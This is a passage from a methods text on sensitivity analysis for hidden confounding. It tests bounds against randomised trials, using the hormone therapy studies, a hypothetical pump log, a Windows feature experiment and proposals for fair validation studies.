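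The ratios tended to fall the longer a woman had been taking hormones. The observational figures came mostly from long-term users, while the trial figures came from women who had started more recently. After Prentice and colleagues controlled for time since starting and for recorded confounders, the two studies gave similar results, although some difference remained for stroke.

The commentary *Point* explains the mechanism. Hormones raised the risk of a heart attack in the first years of use, but the observational studies began with women who were already taking them, most of whom had passed that period. The nurses' questionnaires also recorded hormone use only every two years, so if a nurse started hormones soon after one questionnaire and had a heart attack before the next, the analysis counted her as a non-user.

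The same error could occur in a pump log with no confounding. The utility might choose by coin toss which pumps to restart, but start its log an hour later and leave out pumps that have already failed.

| | Restarted | Left alone |
|---|---|---|
| Pumps at the start | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Failed in the first hour (not logged) | 300 | 20 |
| Failed later that day (logged) | 97 | 200 |
| All failures | 397 | 220 |

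Restarting raises the number of failures by 80%, but in the log the failure rate is 1% with a restart and 2% without one. The logged association has an E-value of 3.4, meaning that a hidden confounder could explain it away if it were associated with both restarting and failure by risk ratios of 3.4 each. An engineer could correctly rule out such a confounder and still be wrong about the restart.

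*Observational studies analyzed like randomized experiments* (Hernán, Alonso and colleagues, 2008) reanalysed the Nurses' Health Study to avoid this error. It treated the records as a series of trials, each comparing women who had just started hormones with eligible women who had not, regardless of whether they later stopped or started.

| Group or period | Rate of heart disease, starters relative to non-starters | 95% confidence interval |
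|---|---|---|
| First two years | 1.42 | 0.92 to 2.20 |
| Whole follow-up | 0.96 | 0.78 to 1.18 |
| Within 10 years of menopause | 0.84 | 0.61 to 1.14 |
| More than 10 years after menopause | 1.12 | 0.84 to 1.48 |

The apparent benefit of about 40% had disappeared, although the data came from the same study. Hernán and colleagues conclude that differences in time since menopause and length of follow-up could largely explain why the two studies disagreed. The trial showed a similar pattern. *Advances in hormone replacement therapy* gives its risk ratios as 0.89 for women less than 10 years past menopause, 1.22 for those 10 to 19 years past it, and 1.71 for those 20 or more years past it. However, the confidence intervals in the reanalysis are wide, so they are also compatible with some remaining confounding.

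Later evidence is mixed. *Contemporary menopausal hormone therapy and risk of cardiovascular disease*, a Swedish study that also compares starters with non-starters, found ratios between 0.93 and 1.13 for the main oral therapies. But in *A systematic review and meta-analysis of effects of menopausal hormone therapy*, the observational studies still show 21% fewer heart attacks among users. The women in the trials were older and had more underlying disease, which may explain part of the difference.

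### A lower limit on the confounding in the WHI data

*Hidden yet quantifiable* (De Bartolomeis, Abad and colleagues, 2023) introduced the test described earlier, which uses a trial to rule out values of Λ that are too small. The paper applies the test to the WHI and compares the resulting lower limit with the tipping point at which the apparent effect could be zero. The paper's Γ is the Λ of the marginal sensitivity model.

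| Outcome and women included | Tipping point | Lower limit on Λ from the trial |
|---|---|---|
| Heart disease, all women | 1.164 | 1.224 |
| Heart disease, no earlier hormone use | 1.017 | 1.009 |
| Stroke, all women | 1.172 | 1.207 |
| Stroke, no earlier hormone use | 1.017 | 1.052 |

If the lower limit is above the tipping point, the confounding is strong enough to overturn the observational result. This was true for both outcomes when the data included women who had used hormones for up to 20 years. When the data excluded previous users, it was true only for stroke, which fits what Prentice and colleagues found.

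The better result for heart disease only weakly supports the observational study. A tipping point of 1.017 means the smaller data set showed almost no effect, so there was little for a confounder to overturn.

Even without the trial, the tipping point of 1.164 for all women would have shown that a weak confounder could explain the result. For a rare harm, the tipping point is roughly the ratio of the two rates, so 1.164 corresponds to a reduction of only about 14%.

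De Bartolomeis and colleagues call time since starting hormones a hidden confounder. The label fits poorly, because women who never took hormones have no such time, so it can't have influenced their choice. The difference is between two treatments, starting hormones and continuing them after years without a heart attack. The test can't distinguish this from confounding, and they acknowledge that it may register any difference in effect between the trial and the observational study as confounding. An analyst who saw only the limit of 1.224 might look for an unrecorded characteristic of the women when the problem was the date the records began.

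### Learned treatment rules scored on the trial

Kallus and Zhou used the WHI data to test their method for learning decision rules that hold up under hidden confounding. They learned rules from 48,458 women in the observational study and scored them on 13,594 women in the trial. The baseline was to treat nobody.

The outcome was each woman's measured systolic blood pressure, minus a fixed bonus if she had taken hormones. Kallus and Zhou invented the bonus to represent benefits such as relief from symptoms, and varied it to see how the methods behaved when treatment was good for few women or for many.

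| Size of the bonus | Methods that assume no hidden confounding | Confounding-robust method |
|---|---|---|
| Small, so treatment is bad for almost everyone | Did harm | Avoided the harm, but could not improve on treating nobody |
| Moderate (about 0.7 to 1) | Did harm | Improved on the baseline at moderate values of Λ |
| Large (about 1 to 1.5) | Improved on the baseline | Did worse than the ordinary methods because it treated too few women |

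With moderate bonuses, the robust rules tended to treat younger women, which is consistent with the trial's finding that hormones were riskier long after menopause.

This is good evidence that the method can prevent harm from real confounding, because the records came from women's actual choices and the scores came from a real trial. But the bonus was the same for every treated woman in both data sets, so only the blood pressure part of the outcome could be confounded. The test doesn't show how the method would have handled heart disease.

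Kallus and Zhou also show how someone might have chosen Λ from the observational records. They left out one recorded feature at a time and found that the odds of treatment mostly changed by factors between 0.8 and 1.2, though features such as age had a larger influence. They argue that if no hidden factor could be as informative as age, the rule should be safe for confounding up to about 1.2.

They compared rules learned with different values of Λ. A rule learned with Λ = 1.05 could do considerable harm if the true value was between 1.1 and 1.2. A rule learned with Λ = 1.14 remained safe for true values up to 1.2 and lost little if the confounding was weaker, so they suggest 1.14.

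This leaves little margin. A factor of 0.8 is as strong as one of 1.25, so some recorded features were already outside the range that the rule covers. De Bartolomeis and colleagues' lower limit of 1.224 for heart disease is also above 1.2. It shows that ordinary-looking benchmarks can understate the confounding in the same study, though it doesn't prove that 1.14 was too low for blood pressure, which is a different outcome.

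### A new feature in Windows

Young and Dillon had experimental and observational data from the same two weeks of December 2022. Microsoft switched on a new Windows feature for a random 2.6% of 435,170 devices. In a separate group of 445,286 devices, users had chosen the feature on 4.5%. The two groups had similar hardware and patterns of use, so differences between them are unlikely to explain any disagreement between the experimental and observational results.

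The researchers estimated the feature's effect on two outcomes, a general measure of performance and the event the feature was meant to change. They dropped devices whose users were very unlikely to choose the feature, then adjusted for the recorded features with carefully tuned models. For the general measure, all five estimation methods agreed with the experiment within sampling error. For the targeted event, all five overstated the effect. The closest estimate was a 54% reduction, compared with 43% in the experiment.

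| | General measure | Targeted event |
|---|---|---|
| Observational estimate | Matched the experiment | Too large by 11 percentage points |
| Robustness value | 1.31% | 74.8% |

The robustness values made the accurate estimate look fragile and the biased one look very secure.

Both values were calculated correctly. A robustness value is low for any effect that is small compared with the unexplained variation in the outcome. The effect on the general measure was tiny, so even a weak confounder could have produced it. The effect on the targeted event was so large that no plausible confounder could have produced all of it. The experiment confirmed that the feature made the event much less likely.

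Benchmarking did not reveal the error in the size of the effect either. No recorded feature predicted the targeted event well, so Young and Dillon used a benchmark from the general measure, where total device use was the strongest confounder. A hidden factor that strong would have moved the estimated effect on the targeted event by about one percentage point, but the actual error was 11 points, so a range based on this benchmark would have been too narrow to include the true effect.

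The best warning came from checking how well the recorded data predicted the targeted event, which is simpler than a sensitivity analysis. Among devices with the feature, the predictions were hardly better than chance, which suggests that the event's main causes were missing from the records. Young and Dillon recommend using this check alongside the sensitivity analysis. They also note that in a well-known job-training data set, the estimates most sensitive to confounding were furthest from the experimental result. Robustness values can therefore identify the worst estimates in some data sets, but Young and Dillon warn against relying on them to do so.

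Some errors came from poorly fitted models rather than from confounding. When Young and Dillon used such models, the estimates for the general measure were no closer to the experimental result than a raw comparison was. One model left at its default settings gave an effect of −55 on a measure that averaged about 4. A sensitivity analysis built around such an estimate would start from the wrong value.

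### Coverage and width in other tests

*Coverage* is how often a range contains the true answer. Simulations can measure it directly because the researchers set the true strength of the confounding. *Omitted-Variable Sensitivity Analysis for Generalizing Randomized Trials* (2026) does this for a related problem, where a trial's result may not apply to another population because a hidden factor that changes the effect is more common there. The ranges never contained the true effect when the assumed limit on the hidden factor's strength was below its true strength, and they became valid once the limit was above it.

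Adding a 95% allowance for sampling error raised coverage to 100%, even when the assumed limit on hidden factors was zero, because the allowance alone was wide enough to include the truth. High coverage in a small study may therefore be weak evidence that the limit was reasonable.

The failure can also be more gradual. In simulations for *A sensitivity analysis for the average derivative effect* (2025), 95% intervals contained the true value far too rarely when the assumed limit was at most half the true one. Coverage also fell as the hidden factor's effect on the outcome grew, so a limit that is too low may reduce coverage only slightly when that effect is small.

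Researchers can also check whether a method raises false alarms. *Sensitivity Analysis for Unmeasured Confounding via Effect Extrapolation* (2021) analyses a randomised trial of AIDS treatments as if nobody knew that treatment had been assigned at random. The method correctly indicated that further confounders were unlikely to overturn the result. In the heart catheter data discussed earlier, by contrast, adding one hypothetical confounder made the apparent harm indistinguishable from zero.

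A cautious benchmark can make the range too wide to use. *Student Log-Data from a Randomized Evaluation of Educational Technology* (2018) examines whether asking educational software for many hints affects pupils' test scores. Allowing for a hidden factor as important as pupils' earlier scores gave ranges that ran from large harms to substantial benefits. That benchmark may be too pessimistic, because earlier scores are usually the most important feature to record, and studies that include them often reproduce experimental results.

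### What a fair test would need

At a Λ of 2, the bound on the action risk in the pump log is 3%. If the utility ran a trial and found a risk of 6%, that would show that Λ was higher than 2 or that another assumption had failed. It would not refute the bound, which holds only under those assumptions. A trial can therefore test whether people choose Λ well, but only if they choose it by a stated rule before they see the result, because someone who picks Λ afterwards can always find a value whose range includes the answer.

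The trial and the records must also address the same question. For their comparison, De Bartolomeis and colleagues must assume that the trial was properly randomised, that the observational data include every kind of person in the trial, and that the average effect is the same in both for people with the same recorded features. The hormone studies show that the comparison must also start from the same moment in both. Otherwise, a sensitivity bound may be blamed for an error it was never meant to cover.

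One good design makes the randomised and observational comparisons within a single study. Bolland, Grey and colleagues (2015), in *Concordance of Results from Randomized and Observational Analyses within the Same Study*, used a Women's Health Initiative trial of calcium and vitamin D in which the 36,282 participants could also take their own supplements. They compared the assigned supplement with placebo among women who took none of their own. Within the placebo group, they also compared women who chose to take supplements with those who did not. An analyst could compute a bound from the women's own choices and check it against the randomised comparison.

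A fair test would need many pairs of randomised trials and observational studies that were not chosen for their conflicting results. The hormone case is famous because the trial contradicted the earlier studies, so it is weak evidence of how often bounds fail. The RCT DUPLICATE initiative is a better starting point because it pairs randomised trials with observational studies designed to emulate them. *Assessing the replicability of RCTs in RWE emulations* (2024) uses these pairs to assess whether both kinds of study show an effect. The same pairs could be used to check whether bounds computed from the observational data contained the trial results.

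Even if every bound held, it would take 59 independent comparisons with trials to show with 95% confidence that the procedure fails less than 5% of the time. The trials' sampling error makes this harder. The WHI's ratio for heart disease could plausibly be anywhere from 1.02 to 1.63, so it would be unclear whether an upper bound of 1.2 had failed.

The test would also have to score the width of the bounds. A procedure that set no limit on Λ would report a range of 1% to 51% for the pump log. That range would contain the true risk, but the utility could never use it to approve a restart. For a safety decision, the most useful scores would be how many of the actions the procedure approved exceeded the risk ceiling and how many of the safe actions it refused.
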